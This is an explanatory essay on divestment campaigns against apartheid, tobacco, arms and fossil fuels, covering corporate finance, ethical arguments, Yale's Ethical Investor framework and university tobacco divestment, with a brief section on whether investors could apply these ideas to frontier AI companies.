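# Divestment from apartheid, tobacco, arms and fossil fuels, and what it implies for financing frontier AI

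## The four campaigns and what it means to finance a company

Divestment means selling a company's shares or bonds, or refusing to buy them, for reasons other than financial risk and return. A share is part ownership of a company, and a bond is a loan to it that investors can trade. Since the 1960s, campaigners have asked universities, churches, pension funds and governments to divest from companies with ties to apartheid South Africa, and later from producers of tobacco, weapons and fossil fuels. Campaigners mostly ask institutional investors, which pool money and invest it on behalf of other people. Many of these investors hold large sums for decades and also profess a public or moral purpose that campaigners can appeal to.

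Much of the disagreement about divestment comes down to a rather dry matter: who receives the money when somebody buys or sells a share.

### How a company gets money

A company ordinarily gets its money from customers, and a profitable one can pay for much of its growth out of earnings. For more, it has to turn to outsiders. It can borrow from a bank or sell bonds, paying interest until it repays the loan on a fixed date. It can also sell new shares. It never has to repay that money, but the buyers become part-owners. OpenStax's *Overview of US Financial Markets*, a textbook chapter, describes companies commonly using bank loans and other short-term credit for immediate needs and bonds for longer-term ones. The official US investor guide *Stocks* lists paying off debt, launching products and building facilities among the uses of money raised by selling new shares.

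A young company usually sells its new shares privately, in funding rounds. It agrees a price with a handful of venture capital funds, larger companies or rich individuals, who pay the company directly. To raise money from the general public later, it can hold an initial public offering (IPO) and list its shares on a stock exchange. Investment banks arrange the sale, and OpenStax puts the cost at 5% to 8% or more of the offering. A listed company can issue more shares later.

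All of this happens in the primary market, where the company itself receives the money. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares and bonds among themselves, and the company receives nothing. The University of Virginia's *Securities Markets* puts the "vast majority" of transactions there. FlatWorld's *Primary and Secondary Markets* (2020) gives the example of Peloton, an American maker of fitness equipment, which raised more than $1.16 billion by selling stock in its September 2019 IPO. Peloton receives nothing when investors resell those shares.

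Suppose a tobacco company issues one million shares, the only ones it has, at $20 each. It receives $20 million, less the banks' fees. Some years later, when the shares trade at $30, a university divests by selling its 50,000 shares to a pension fund for $1.5 million. The university gets the cash and the pension fund gets the shares, with their votes and future dividends, but the sale doesn't change the company's assets.

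The sale could still affect the company indirectly, through its share price. If enough investors refuse to hold the shares, the price has to fall until the remaining investors are willing to buy them. If it falls from $30 to $24, the company must issue 500,000 new shares instead of 400,000 to raise another $12 million, so its existing owners give up a larger part of the business. Buyers who expect each share to bring them $2.40 a year would earn 10% at the new price, compared with 8% at the old one. The return a company must offer to attract investors is its cost of capital, which in this example has risen by two percentage points.

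That chain can fail because a company that doesn't need new money can ignore its share price for a long time, and because other investors may see a bargain at $24 and bid the price back up. In *Financing Our Final Hour*, a study of investor campaigns against global risks, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) judged the financial damage to tobacco, gambling and arms companies negligible for much the same reason, since the campaigns had concentrated on listed shares.

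Debt is different because a bank that makes a loan gives the company money directly, and because loans and bonds fall due, so a company that relies on them has to keep finding lenders. *Divestment*, a report for the University of Cambridge by Quigley, Bugden and Odgers (2020), found that most new finance for fossil fuels comes from bank lending and bond issues. It concluded that an investor may have more effect by restricting debt than by selling shares, partly because state-owned oil companies sell bonds to investors even where they sell few shares or none. In June 2026, Cambridge started moving money to institutions with a greater focus on sustainability, according to Varsity's *University begins divestment from banks financing fossil fuels*.

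### Divestment, exclusion and engagement

Whether a sale counts as divestment depends partly on the motive. A fund that sells its oil shares only because it expects them to lose value has made an ordinary investment decision, even if campaigners celebrate it. Motives are often mixed. Kemp and colleagues report that the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, said it was leaving fossil fuels both because the investments clashed with its work on climate change and because it feared that oil and coal reserves would become worthless.

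Exclusion is a standing rule that bars a fund from holding a named company or a class of companies. The rule can cover companies the fund has never owned. If a fund sells its shares in a company without adopting such a rule, it can buy them back the next year. The rule needs a stated criterion. *Definitions for Responsible Investment Approaches* (2023), published by the industry bodies CFA Institute, Global Sustainable Investment Alliance and PRI to standardize terms, gives the example of a rule that excludes any company with at least 10% of its revenue from tobacco products.

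The effect of such a rule depends heavily on which holdings it covers, and campaigners and institutions can disagree about this. Large endowments often place their money with outside managers, who pick the companies. Cambridge used dozens of these managers when Quigley and colleagues wrote, and they noted that some institutions' pledges cover only the assets they hold directly. In 2021 Harvard's president said that the university would let its remaining fossil fuel investments expire. Five years later, in *Harvard Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment. Has It Kept Its Promise?*, the student campaigners Hernandez, Mancini and Santelli (2026) accused Harvard of retreating from that commitment. They pointed to thinner reporting and to a fund, majority-owned by Harvard, with an indirect stake in a Californian oil producer, but conceded that the indirect holdings do not technically break the pledge.

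Engagement means using an owner's votes, resolutions and meetings with management to change what a company does. An ordinary share typically carries one vote, and shareholders elect the board. They can also propose resolutions, nominate directors or go to court. An investor can engage first and sell later, though people often present engagement and divestment as rivals because selling a share gives up its vote. Kemp and colleagues cite the investment arm of Legal & General, a British financial company, which warned companies two years in advance that it would sell if they did not meet its standards.

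### The four campaigns

Each campaign borrowed from the ones before it. Sit-ins for divestment from South Africa spread through universities in the United States and abroad during the 1980s, and in 2015 students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania occupied an administration building for 32 days over the college's holdings in oil, gas and coal. Dizon's *The Campus Activist's Guide to Divestment*, published in 2026, explains that activists on American campuses usually target the governing board, which has the final say over the endowment. The guide also reports that since 2021, 21 US states have passed 52 bills against investment policies that weigh environmental, social and governance factors.

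The fossil fuel campaign is the largest by the number of institutions that have signed up. Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database* lists 1,731 institutions worth about $40.76 trillion. That figure is the total size of the institutions, not the amount they sold. For example, Cambridge's endowment fund, worth £3.5 billion at the end of 2019, had 2.8% invested in fossil fuel companies, or roughly £98 million. The campaign network Climate Safe Pensions says that nearly all pension and retirement funds in the United States and Canada still invest in the industry.

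Tobacco has the older stigma, which in universities extends beyond shareholdings to research money. Urai (2026) observes in *Academic collaborations and public health* that many universities defend working with fossil fuel companies when the work serves the energy transition, while many academics regard the tobacco industry's interests as irreconcilable with public health.

| Campaign | Who asked | Whom they asked | Wrong alleged | Main dates | Position in 2026 |
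|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartheid | Students, churches, anti-apartheid groups | Universities, churches, pension funds, US states and cities | Doing business that sustained a government built on racial oppression | Protests from the 1960s; campus peak in the 1980s; majority rule in 1994 | Over; later campaigns treat it as their model |
| Tobacco | Doctors and anti-smoking groups | Universities, pension funds, insurers | Selling an addictive product that kills its users | From the 1980s, spreading in the 1990s | No end point; the industry was still profitable and widely held when Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2024 |
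| Arms | Disarmament groups, churches, students | Banks, pension funds, state investment funds, universities | Making weapons that kill indiscriminately, or arming governments that abuse people | 1990s onward; yearly reports on the funding of nuclear weapons from 2013 | Active; Lewis & Clark College in Oregon ruled out direct investment in weapons makers in 2025, while US colleges have largely rejected the related demands to divest from Israel, by Dizon's account |
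| Fossil fuels | Students, staff, alumni, climate groups such as 350.org | Universities, foundations, churches, pension funds | Driving climate change, and obstructing policy against it | First campus campaigns in 2011; Harvard's announcement in 2021 | Active; 1,731 institutions on Stand.earth's list, with disputes over whether some keep their word |

Of the four campaigns' targets, only apartheid has ended, but that does not by itself show that divestment ended it. Kemp and colleagues write that student protest forced companies including IBM, Ford and General Motors out of South Africa. That is a strong claim, because government sanctions and an uprising inside the country took place in the same decade.

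### Four arguments for withdrawing

Campaigners have given many reasons over the years, and four of them recur.

- The taint argument is that owning part of a wrongful business is itself wrong, whatever selling would change.
- The benefit argument is that it is wrong to profit from harm done to others.
- The leverage argument is that withdrawing money puts financial pressure on a company or government.
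- The stigma argument is that public divestment marks an activity as unacceptable and so makes political action against it easier.

The arguments from taint and benefit, unlike those from leverage and stigma, do not depend on results. In the example, the university's tobacco shares went to a pension fund and the company lost nothing. That should disappoint anyone who urged the sale for leverage, but not anyone who urged it because of taint, since the university no longer owns part of a cigarette company. According to Quigley and colleagues, opponents of divestment in the Cambridge debate called it a hollow gesture. If they were right, that is a serious objection to the leverage argument, but it hardly affects the taint argument. It does not settle the stigma argument either, because a sale that costs the company nothing may still change what voters and legislators think of it. They have to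 know about the sale, however, so a fund that sells quietly creates no stigma.

Taint and benefit can also occur separately. An investor whose shares have lost money for thirty years is still a part-owner of the business, but has no profit to feel guilty about. A university that sells after thirty good years is no longer an owner, but it has already spent the dividends on scholarships and laboratories, and selling does not return that money to anyone.

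### The question about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Kemp and colleagues considered advanced AI as a possible future target for investors. They reported that companies housed 39 of 72 projects to develop AI that matches an average adult across economically relevant tasks, so investors could try to influence those projects. They rated investors' leverage as medium, compared with high for climate change, and recorded no investment campaign about advanced AI.

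The earlier campaigns mostly accused their targets of harm that was already happening. Black South Africans were living under apartheid while students argued about endowments. Smoking kills people, and WHO FCTC (2026), the secretariat of the global tobacco treaty, cites a World Bank estimate that puts its total economic cost at about $1.85 trillion. Fossil fuels and nuclear weapons fit the pattern less well because the worst harms people fear from them are still to come, though the climate is already warming and two cities have suffered nuclear attack.

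People accuse AI companies of present harms, but the gravest harm feared, a catastrophe that could extend to human extinction, has not happened, and experts dispute how likely it is. Kemp and colleagues accept that the probability of many global risks is highly uncertain and potentially very low, and they propose that investors act on any risk that is plausible given current knowledge, without setting a numerical threshold. That will not persuade an investor who doubts that the danger is plausible. Arguments from taint and benefit do not easily avoid this doubt either. A campaigner who uses them does not have to prove that selling works, but they still require a wrong that the investor shares in or profits from. It is an open question whether building something that may end in disaster, according to some experts but not others, is a wrong of that kind.

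## The view that owners must correct the harm their companies do

*The Ethical Investor* (1972) argues that an owner who objects to what a company does should first try to make it stop, and treats selling as close to a last resort. The four arguments for withdrawing all treat a sale as the natural response. John Simon, a law professor at Yale, wrote the book with two graduate students there, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann, and it grew out of a 1969 seminar on Yale's own investments. According to Yale's *Ethical Investing Policy*, the Yale Corporation, which governs the university, adopted the book's guidelines in April 1972, a month after publication, and several other universities later used them as a blueprint.

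### The moral minimum

Simon, Powers and Gunnemann distinguished two kinds of obligation. A negative injunction forbids people to cause harm, and an affirmative duty requires them to do good. A chemical company that poisons a river breaks a negative injunction, while one that declines to pay for a clinic in a poor town nearby has at most neglected an affirmative duty. They held companies only to the negative injunction, which they took to require both avoiding injury and correcting any injury the company has caused. They called this the "moral minimum". *The University as a Shareholder and Investor in Publicly Held Corporations*, Mundheim's law review essay on their book, illustrates the limit with a company that expands a plant. The company may have to reduce the disruption the expansion causes, but it owes nothing for conditions that would have existed anyway.

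Peat (1973) pointed out in *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility* that the moral minimum doesn't require companies to promote the general welfare, so it isn't open to the objection, common among critics of corporate responsibility, that companies are bad at doing so.

The scope of the duty depends on what counts as social injury. The book defines this as the harmful impact that a company's activities "are found to have on consumers, employees, or other persons". The definition applies particularly to activities that break, or obstruct the enforcement of, national or international rules protecting people's "health, safety, or basic freedoms". A legal activity can also cause social injury. In one of the book's hypothetical cases, a company does so by discharging industrial waste into waterways, in apparent compliance with inadequate pollution laws.

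The definition of social injury has one exclusion, which is doing business with other companies that cause such injury. A bank therefore does not cause social injury merely by lending to a polluting mine, nor does a chipmaker merely by supplying an AI developer. Without some such limit, responsibility would spread to electricity suppliers, caterers and nearly everyone else in the economy, and Peat reports that the authors thought a "clean" portfolio impossible in any case. Still, the line is a little arbitrary, since a mine's only lender may have far more power over it than a small shareholder. The exclusion also mentions only companies, not governments. It did not stop Yale from barring certain oil companies in 2006 because Sudan's government depended on oil revenue while it and its militias committed atrocities in Darfur.

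### Kew Gardens

A company's duty to correct harm does not automatically pass to its shareholders. A university that bought its shares from another investor did not dump the company's waste, and it gave the company no money. *The Ethical Investor* uses the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese to argue that shareholders can still have a duty to act.

Winston Moseley killed Kitty Genovese in Kew Gardens, New York, on March 13, 1964. Two weeks later the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched for more than half an hour while he attacked her three times, and that nobody called the police until she was dead. The Kew Gardens principle, named after the case, holds that bystanders can have a duty to help even if they had no part in causing the injury, depending on need, proximity, capability and whether they are the last resort.

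Suppose a university owns 1% of a chemical company whose solvent is leaking into a town's drinking water. The need is great because people are drinking the water. Proximity depends mostly on knowing about the harm, so a university a thousand miles away can still be close to the problem if a student group has sent its trustees the test results. The university has some capability because it can vote, write to the directors and join other owners in proposing a resolution, all with little money or effort, though 1% will not win a vote. Last resort depends on who else is likely to act. The university can reasonably wait if a regulator is about to stop the leak, but its duty is stronger if the law sets no limit for this solvent and the largest shareholders have stayed quiet.

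The newspaper's story was badly wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, went back to the trial record and found no evidence that 38 people had watched the murder or that the witnesses had all done nothing. Three of the five neighbors who testified had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing the stabbing. One shouted and frightened Moseley off. Genovese then walked out of sight around the building, and Moseley attacked her again in a stairwell that no trial witness could see. Decades later, residents claimed that neighbors had called the police. But two witnesses behaved badly enough that the prosecution kept them out of court, fearing that their "horrible conduct" would distract the jury.

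The correction does not affect the principle, because what bystanders ought to do does not depend on what these neighbors did. If anything, it makes the comparison with shareholders closer. Many of the neighbors had only a fragment to go on, such as a scream or two people standing close together, and an outside shareholder often has little more. Finding out more costs money, and a small college can't investigate as Harvard did when it had to decide what to do about its shares in Gulf Oil. Peat describes how an assistant to Harvard's president worked on the question full-time for many weeks, including a trip to Angola, where the company operated.

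Peat considered the principle a major weakness of the book because it offered a metaphor in place of an analysis of what investors cause. Peat objected that trading existing shares on a stock exchange is not the same as supplying a company with new capital. That is correct, and it would refute a claim that the university had paid for the leak. But the university has the same votes whoever sold it the shares, so the objection is much weaker against a duty based on being able to help.

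### From a finding to a sale

The procedure starts with a complaint from somebody in the university, so that no committee goes looking for issues. Universities may not buy shares in order to campaign. A council investigates the complaint and makes a recommendation to the trustees. After a finding of social injury, the university votes for shareholder resolutions that would reduce the injury and against those that would prevent its reduction, unless the proposed means are ineffective or unreasonable. It can also press the management directly. Peat counts twelve steps in the book, in rough order of aggressiveness. Refusing to buy shares is the mildest, and selling them is only slightly stronger. Public statements in support of other shareholder action rank above a lawsuit.

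A sale also requires that the injury be grave, and that the university and others be unlikely to remove the grave part of it within a reasonable time by using shareholders' rights. The voting and divestment rules in Yale's *Ethical Investing Policy* have exceptions. If being the only one to correct the harm would put a company at a serious disadvantage against rivals that cause the same harm, the university first seeks a change across the industry. If the problem needs government action, the university only urges management to seek it. If acting would damage the university's educational work, for example by deeply dividing its members, it does not act. Private funds have no shareholder resolutions, so Yale can instead complain to the fund's manager, drop the manager or, as a last resort, dispose of its stake.

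In *The Ethical Investor*, a 1972 letter in the Harvard Crimson defending Harvard's decision to keep its Gulf shares, Simon explains why selling comes so late. He argued that people meet their moral responsibilities by finding effective ways to reduce harm, not by avoiding contamination, which he called a "futile quest". After a sale, the share price recovers within a day or so, a few alert buyers profit from the dip, and the management is rid of a critic.

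That view directly challenges the taint argument, but it doesn't fully explain why the book tells universities to sell as a last step. A university considers selling only after it has concluded that owners cannot change the company. Simon and his co-authors compared selling at that point to an infantryman who has run out of ammunition and throws his rifle at the enemy, "a terminal act which may help slightly". If only results counted, the university might do as much good by keeping the shares and spending the dividends well. The instruction to sell makes more sense if remaining an owner of a gravely harmful business is also wrong in itself. The book's authors ranked effectiveness above purity, but they still gave purity some weight.

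Yale has applied the standard for more than fifty years, with varied results. Its own overview covers the decisions up to 2018, and Yale Daily News (2022, 2024) and The College Fix's *Yale activists strike out on oil, Israel, and weapons divestment* cover later ones.

| Date | Target | Yale's judgment | What Yale did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1994 | Companies operating in South Africa | A duty to contribute to peaceful change | Pressed for fair employment; sold shares of 17 companies, worth about $23 million |
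| 1994–1996 | Tobacco companies | Possible injury in marketing, not in manufacture | Kept the shares; backed resolutions on health warnings and sales to minors |
| 2006 | Oil companies in Sudan | Grave social injury | Excluded certain companies; sold one holding |
| 2014 | Climate change | Grave threat to human welfare | Backed resolutions on disclosure and strategy; wrote to fund managers |
| 2018 | Shops selling assault weapons to the public | Grave social injury | Excluded them |
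| 2021–2022 | Fossil fuel companies | New principles for judging individual producers | Advisory committee ruled ExxonMobil and Chevron ineligible |
| 2024 | Weapons makers | Military weapons below the threshold of grave injury | Excluded only makers of assault weapons that sell to the public |
| January 2026 | Palantir, BP and other oil and gas companies, military weapons makers | Criteria not met | Advisory committee declined to recommend divestment |

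Yale's response to South Africa follows the book's approach most closely. Yale talked to the companies, sent a ten-member delegation to the country in 1986 and sold its shares where it saw no prospect of change. Its fossil fuel rulings follow the approach less closely. According to Mundheim, the authors wanted a university to act only on companies whose shares it held. Yale's advisory committee does not know what is in the endowment, so it judged ExxonMobil and Chevron without knowing whether Yale owned shares in either. Such a ruling is an exclusion, and it can hardly be the last step in an owner's effort to correct a company. Some of the older reasoning survived, though. Committee members told the Yale Daily News that they wanted to reward companies moving toward cleaner energy, and that a company could get off the list by ending its harmful practices.

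### Thousands of owners

A duty to act only as a last resort seems to excuse everybody, because a large company has thousands of shareholders and each of them can point to another who could act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Manning and colleagues have doubts about the Genovese story, but they accept the experimental finding it inspired, that people are more likely to help when they are alone than when others are present.

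But if every owner waits for the others to act, nobody corrects the harm and none of them is excused. It makes more sense to ask whether somebody else is correcting the harm than whether somebody else could. Yale's rules work roughly this way. After a finding of injury, the university votes its shares to reduce that injury, whatever the other owners do. Before selling, it must consider its own efforts "together with any action taken by others".

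Brown University took another view in 2024, when it rejected a proposal to divest from ten companies over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The Brown Daily Herald (2024) reported that Brown's indirect holdings made up 0.009% of the companies' market value, and that the university thought this too little to be "directly responsible for social harm". That may be right, but about 11,000 investors with stakes of that size would own all ten companies outright, and by the same reasoning none of them would be directly responsible. Simon, Powers and Gunnemann asked whether the company did harm and then what its owner could do about it, whereas Brown's test had become whether the investment itself did harm, as a second article in The Brown Daily Herald (2024) explained.

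Brown's better defense was that it lacked the capability to act. It held none of the ten companies directly, so it had no votes of its own to cast. Mundheim, who admired the book, would have let a university ignore an issue when its stake in the company was trivial.

### Who makes the finding

In the book's scheme, the trustees make the decisions and appoint a twelve-member council to advise them. The council consists of three professors, three students, three alumni, a trustee, an administrator and another employee. The trustees must give its advice presumptive weight but can overrule it. Yale has an eight-member advisory committee of students, alumni, faculty and staff. Macey (2013), then a member, explained that it makes recommendations to a committee of the Corporation, which can then recommend a policy to the full Corporation.

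These bodies also need a standard for judging companies' conduct, and the authors based theirs partly on opinions that many people in the university appear to hold. In a hypothetical case about a company that supplied computers for missile launchers in Egypt, they made no finding because campus opinion would have been too hard to establish. Mundheim wondered whether this approach could lead to a finding against a cosmetics company for wasting resources on frivolities. He thought a narrower test, which counted only conduct that breaks the law or frustrates its purpose, would be more objective. But it would also clear the company that discharged its waste legally. He considered leaving social judgments to politics altogether, but conceded that government cannot deal with every problem and that business can put disproportionate pressure on it.

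Yale has since moved toward both limits. In 1989 the Corporation's committee confined shareholder action to substantial injuries that the university could judge by criteria "reflecting broad moral consensus within the academic community". In 2013 it reaffirmed this and advised against supporting resolutions on conduct that complies with laws in which a democracy has balanced competing interests. The waste discharge might well count as such conduct, although Yale can issue separate guidance on a particular industry, as it did for tobacco.

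Elsewhere, too, consensus has become a condition for acting. Princeton's committee declined to recommend divestment from Israel in March 2025, and its chair wrote that there could be no divestment without the possibility of consensus (Perry, 2025, *Israel Divestment Gets Thumbs Down from Princeton Resources Committee*). In October 2026 the trustees told the committee to dispose quickly of petitions that lack that potential (The Daily Princetonian, 2026, *Trustees advise dissociation committee to 'quickly dispose' of some petitions*). Smith College (2026) lists community consensus among its five principles, and Columbia's committee rejected a proposal that failed its "broad consensus test", according to The Jerusalem Post. Consensus is one of five criteria at Dartmouth, according to The Dartmouth, and the committee there rejected a proposal about Israel by nine votes to zero in 2025.

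Such a rule is reasonable in one respect, because a university that takes sides in a bitter dispute may make academic work harder for those who disagree. But it is a poor way to find out whether a company does harm. Solvent in drinking water is equally poisonous whether or not a campus agrees about it. The rule also tends to end an inquiry when people dispute the harm, which is when a careful investigation would be most useful.

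The authors expected the standard to become more exact case by case, as common law does, which requires committees to explain their decisions. *Dartmouth College Committee Rejects Anti-Israel Divestment Proposal* (Pierre, 2025) says that Dartmouth's committee gave its reasons in a lengthy report. In its rejection email in January 2026, Yale gave as its reason that "neither topic meets criteria for a divestment recommendation", according to the student newspaper, quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). The students could not tell from that sentence whether the committee thought the harm was too slight or thought shareholders could still correct it. They appealed to the Corporation through Action Network, a campaigning site, asking that Yale's money go to their futures instead of to companies that endanger them. That request concerns what Yale's money supports, so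 it would still apply even if shareholders could not change what the companies do.

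## The view that it is wrong to own or profit from a harmful business: tobacco

An investor can object to owning a company even if no shareholder vote will ever change what it does. Tobacco is a good test of this objection because cigarettes harm people who use them exactly as the makers intend. Shareholders can ask a chemical company to fix a leak and keep selling solvent, but a cigarette company has no comparable fix to make. In 1990, a ruling by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, forced tobacco companies to let their shareholders vote for the first time on leaving the tobacco business by 2000. *Harvard and CUNY Shedding Stocks in Tobacco* (Lewin, 1990) reported that the proposals failed. Tobacco brought in half of Philip Morris's sales but more than 70% of its profits, according to *Colleges Must Eliminate Tobacco Stocks From Their Portfolios*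 (1990), an essay by the doctor and anti-smoking campaigner Alan Blum.

Shareholders could ask for smaller changes, as Yale did when it kept its tobacco shares, but a tobacco company that agreed to all of them would still make its money from cigarettes.

### What makes a shareholder a partner

In 1990 Edith Everett, a trustee of the City University of New York (CUNY), urged her board to sell its tobacco stock, arguing that "owning a stock makes one a partner in that company". A partner in a small business usually helps to run it, pays for part of it and takes part of the profits, so her comparison combines the taint and benefit arguments with a separate claim that the owner's money contributes to the harm.

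Sandbu (2012), in *Stakeholder Duties*, separates these claims with a story about a burglar just out of jail who needs money for lock picks and a crowbar. An investor provides it in return for the loot, less a salary for the burglar. The investor has made the burglaries possible and will profit from them, and the burglar is working partly on the investor's behalf. In a second version, the burglar sells certificates to hundreds or thousands of people, and the investor buys one for a cent from an earlier buyer, hoping to resell it. This investor gives the burglar nothing and may never see any loot, but Sandbu thinks there is still something wrong with holding the certificate.

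The second story is much closer to the stock market, and it refutes the claim about contribution. A listed company can raise money without any particular investor, and someone who buys existing shares gives it none. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, asks whether one shopper's purchase of factory-farmed meat contributes to the harm. The shopper at least pays for the product, whereas most shareholders give the company no money.

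Sandbu points out that if each investor were responsible for the growth that investors make possible as a group, the original buyers of a company's shares would be the guiltiest. People who financed BP long ago would bear more responsibility for its 2010 oil spill than the people who owned it at the time. This objection is a little weaker for tobacco, since anyone who bought newly issued shares after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking could have known what they were financing. Even so, only those buyers would be guilty on this view. Sandbu accepts one clear exception, a bank that lends to a company with no other source of money.

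The taint argument requires an account of how people can share in a wrong without making any difference to it. The Berkeley philosopher Christopher Kutz gives one in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000). He holds every airman in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 accountable for the firestorm, even if the city would have burned without him, because each intentionally took part in the raid.

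Shareholders may not take part in a company in this sense. Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, examines how and why investors acquire shares and concludes that they take part in the stock market rather than in any one company. Sandbu's account avoids this problem because it does not depend on an investor's motive. On this account, the founders of a company authorize its managers to act for them, and anyone who later buys a share takes over a founder's place. Owners can give this authority without knowing what the managers will decide. In an example Sandbu borrows from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, Peter lets Rita choose their holiday, and both are then committed to going wherever she picks. Bondholders have only a contract with the company, so in Sandbu's view they bear much less responsibility.

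This is the most persuasive version of the taint argument, and it fits tobacco better than most industries. Philip Morris shareholders can hardly claim that nobody authorized the sale of cigarettes, as BP shareholders can about an oil spill. This version is also narrower than the everyday idea of taint, in which mere association with a company is enough. Sandbu rejects that idea because people who hold it stigmatize blameless employees and usually forget the investors. In Sandbu's view, the size of a holding doesn't matter, but ignorance or an inability to change anything can reduce a shareholder's responsibility.

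One objection to the benefit argument is that there is often nothing wrong with profiting from a harm. A company that makes burglar alarms does well when burglaries rise, and a cancer hospital has more patients because people smoke. Sandbu concludes that financial benefit cannot make investors responsible, but that seems too quick. The alarm company earns its money by protecting people, whereas a tobacco dividend comes out of what smokers paid for cigarettes. Smith denies that shareholders answer for what a company does, but still holds them accountable for their gains from wrongdoing and for helping to put it right. Even a small shareholder has some gain to answer for, though a small one.

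Selling is a poor way to refuse those gains, because the price of a share reflects the profits that buyers expect. An investor who sells is therefore paid in advance for future cigarette sales. Suppose the university in the earlier example, which sold 50,000 tobacco shares at $30, had bought them at $20. It would have made $500,000 on the sale. To act on the benefit argument, it would have to give away that money and its past dividends, perhaps to pay for smokers' treatment.

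The arguments from taint and benefit both assume that selling cigarettes is wrong. At a seminar on socially responsible investing that had spent most of the day on nuclear power and South Africa, Blum asked whether universities should also sell their tobacco shares. A professor replied coldly that no one forces anyone to smoke. When Blum mentioned that Philip Morris had large holdings in a South African cigarette company, the group came to support selling. The professor's point has some force for adults who start smoking knowing the risks. But Blum put the number of new American smokers at more than 1.25 million a year, virtually all of them adolescents, and addiction makes it hard for them to change their minds later.

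### From the doctors' campaign to index funds

Doctors led the campaign. In 1981 a group that Blum coordinated persuaded the American Medical Association to sell several million dollars' worth of tobacco shares from its retirement fund. In 1984 they turned to medical schools in Illinois, where the University of Illinois sold its shares and Loyola refused.

Harvard first considered owning tobacco shares as a question of association. *Harvard Mulls Tobacco Divestment Because of Sales in Third World* (Yoo, 1988) quoted a university document that suggested putting cigarettes in the same category as gambling and prostitution. According to Harvard University's *Harvard's Investment Policy with Regard to Tobacco* (2024), the university wrote in 1988 to the tobacco companies in which it held shares, asking about their marketing in developing countries. Some did not supply the information. Others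 had decided not to follow the World Health Organization's marketing code, or disputed the evidence that tobacco causes disease. Harvard decided in September 1989 to sell because it could not influence the companies and did not wish "to be associated as a shareholder" with such products. It completed the sale in March 1990 and later banned future purchases.

The university's president, Derek Bok, disclosed the sale that May in a letter to three public health students. Blum credits the sale to a newspaper story about Harvard's hypocrisy and to doctors at its School of Public Health, who bought time on the campus radio station to press Bok. The dates make the doctors' role doubtful, because Lewin reported that their advertisement ran in May, about two months after Harvard had finished selling. The advertisement may have hastened the announcement. Bok later denied that protest had played any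 part in the decision to sell.

Harvard's months of silence also suggest why it sold. Nagell, in *Investor responsibility and Norway's Government Pension Fund*, distinguishes an investor's duty to avoid complicity from its duty to consider the signal that a decision sends. A quiet sale can serve only the first. Bok has since explained that he thought the sale would be useless for putting pressure on the companies, and simply believed that Harvard should not make money from a product that harms millions of people.

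Within days of Bok's letter, CUNY's board voted nine to two to sell about $3.5 million of tobacco shares from a $60 million portfolio. One trustee told Lewin that they had known nothing about Harvard's decision. Everett and her husband also sat on the board of the Tobacco Divestment Project, a new Boston group that planned to urge hospitals, universities and public pension funds to divest.

| Investor | Decision on tobacco | Afterwards |
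|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Completed its sale in 1990 and banned future purchases | Held tobacco shares indirectly, through index funds, at the end of 2019 |
| Johns Hopkins | Divested in 1991, calling the shares incompatible with its work on disease | Invests mainly through outside managers, apparently without a tobacco exclusion |
| University of Michigan | Announced divestment in 2000 | Invests partly through pooled funds, apparently without a tobacco exclusion |
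| CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees | Approved a sale in 2000 | Voted nine to three to sell another $550 million, though its advisers wanted to end the ban and put its cost in the billions |
| University of California | Stopped a plan to buy $55 million of tobacco shares in 2001 | Still excludes tobacco, and created its own fund to do so |
| Dartmouth | Voted to divest in 2012 | Told outside managers to avoid tobacco, but held a general index fund at the end of 2025 |
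| Yale and the University of Pennsylvania | Declined to divest | No ban |

In *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* (March 2026), Schanzenbach and Sitkoff listed Harvard, Michigan, Johns Hopkins, Dartmouth and the University of California as having divested from tobacco, and wrote that all except California "have apparently since reversed course". The "apparently" is needed because the evidence for Michigan and Johns Hopkins is mostly a general description of how they invest, while Harvard and Dartmouth seem to have come to hold tobacco again through index funds rather than by deciding to return.

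An index fund pools investors' money to buy shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500. The Harvard Gazette (2019) explained that Harvard now relies more on pooled funds, usually run by outside managers, and less on shares it owns directly. The Harvard Crimson calculated that Harvard indirectly held $98,265 in tobacco through three such funds at the end of 2019. That is about $2.40 for every million dollars of its endowment, although Harvard's public filings cover only about 2% of the endowment. Harvard's investment restrictions do not apply to funds it shares with other investors, so it had not technically broken its rule.

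Index funds make almost everyone with a pension a part-owner of the tobacco industry. This weakens the taint argument, because the fund holds the shares and casts the votes, and people don't buy the S&P 500 in order to be in the cigarette business. But that isn't a complete excuse, since Peter also left the choice to Rita and is still going on the holiday. An investor as large as the University of California can set up a fund without tobacco, while a nurse may have no say in how her pension fund invests, so it would be unreasonable to blame them equally. The benefit argument is hardly affected, because the dividends still reach the investor. The sums are often small, but an investor can estimate them and give them away.

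### Hospitals, medical schools and research money

Critics also accused medical institutions of inconsistency. Harvard received $54 million in research grants from the National Cancer Institute in 1988 while it held tobacco shares. A Massachusetts health official later said those shares were worth about $25 million in the late 1980s. Blum thought that a university with such shares showed contempt for its own researchers' discoveries. Kemp and colleagues write that investor campaigns commonly demand that institutions act consistently with their stated principles, and that this demand is especially important for bodies with higher ideals.

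Inconsistency makes it hard for the trustees to dispute the harm, but it does not prove that owning the shares is wrong, since a hospital could also become consistent by caring less about smoking. A university can be fully consistent about tobacco. Lawrence Bacow, a later president of Harvard, pointed out in 2019 that the university had barred tobacco from campus and refused the industry's research money, whereas it would still need fossil fuels to turn on the lights the day after divesting from them.

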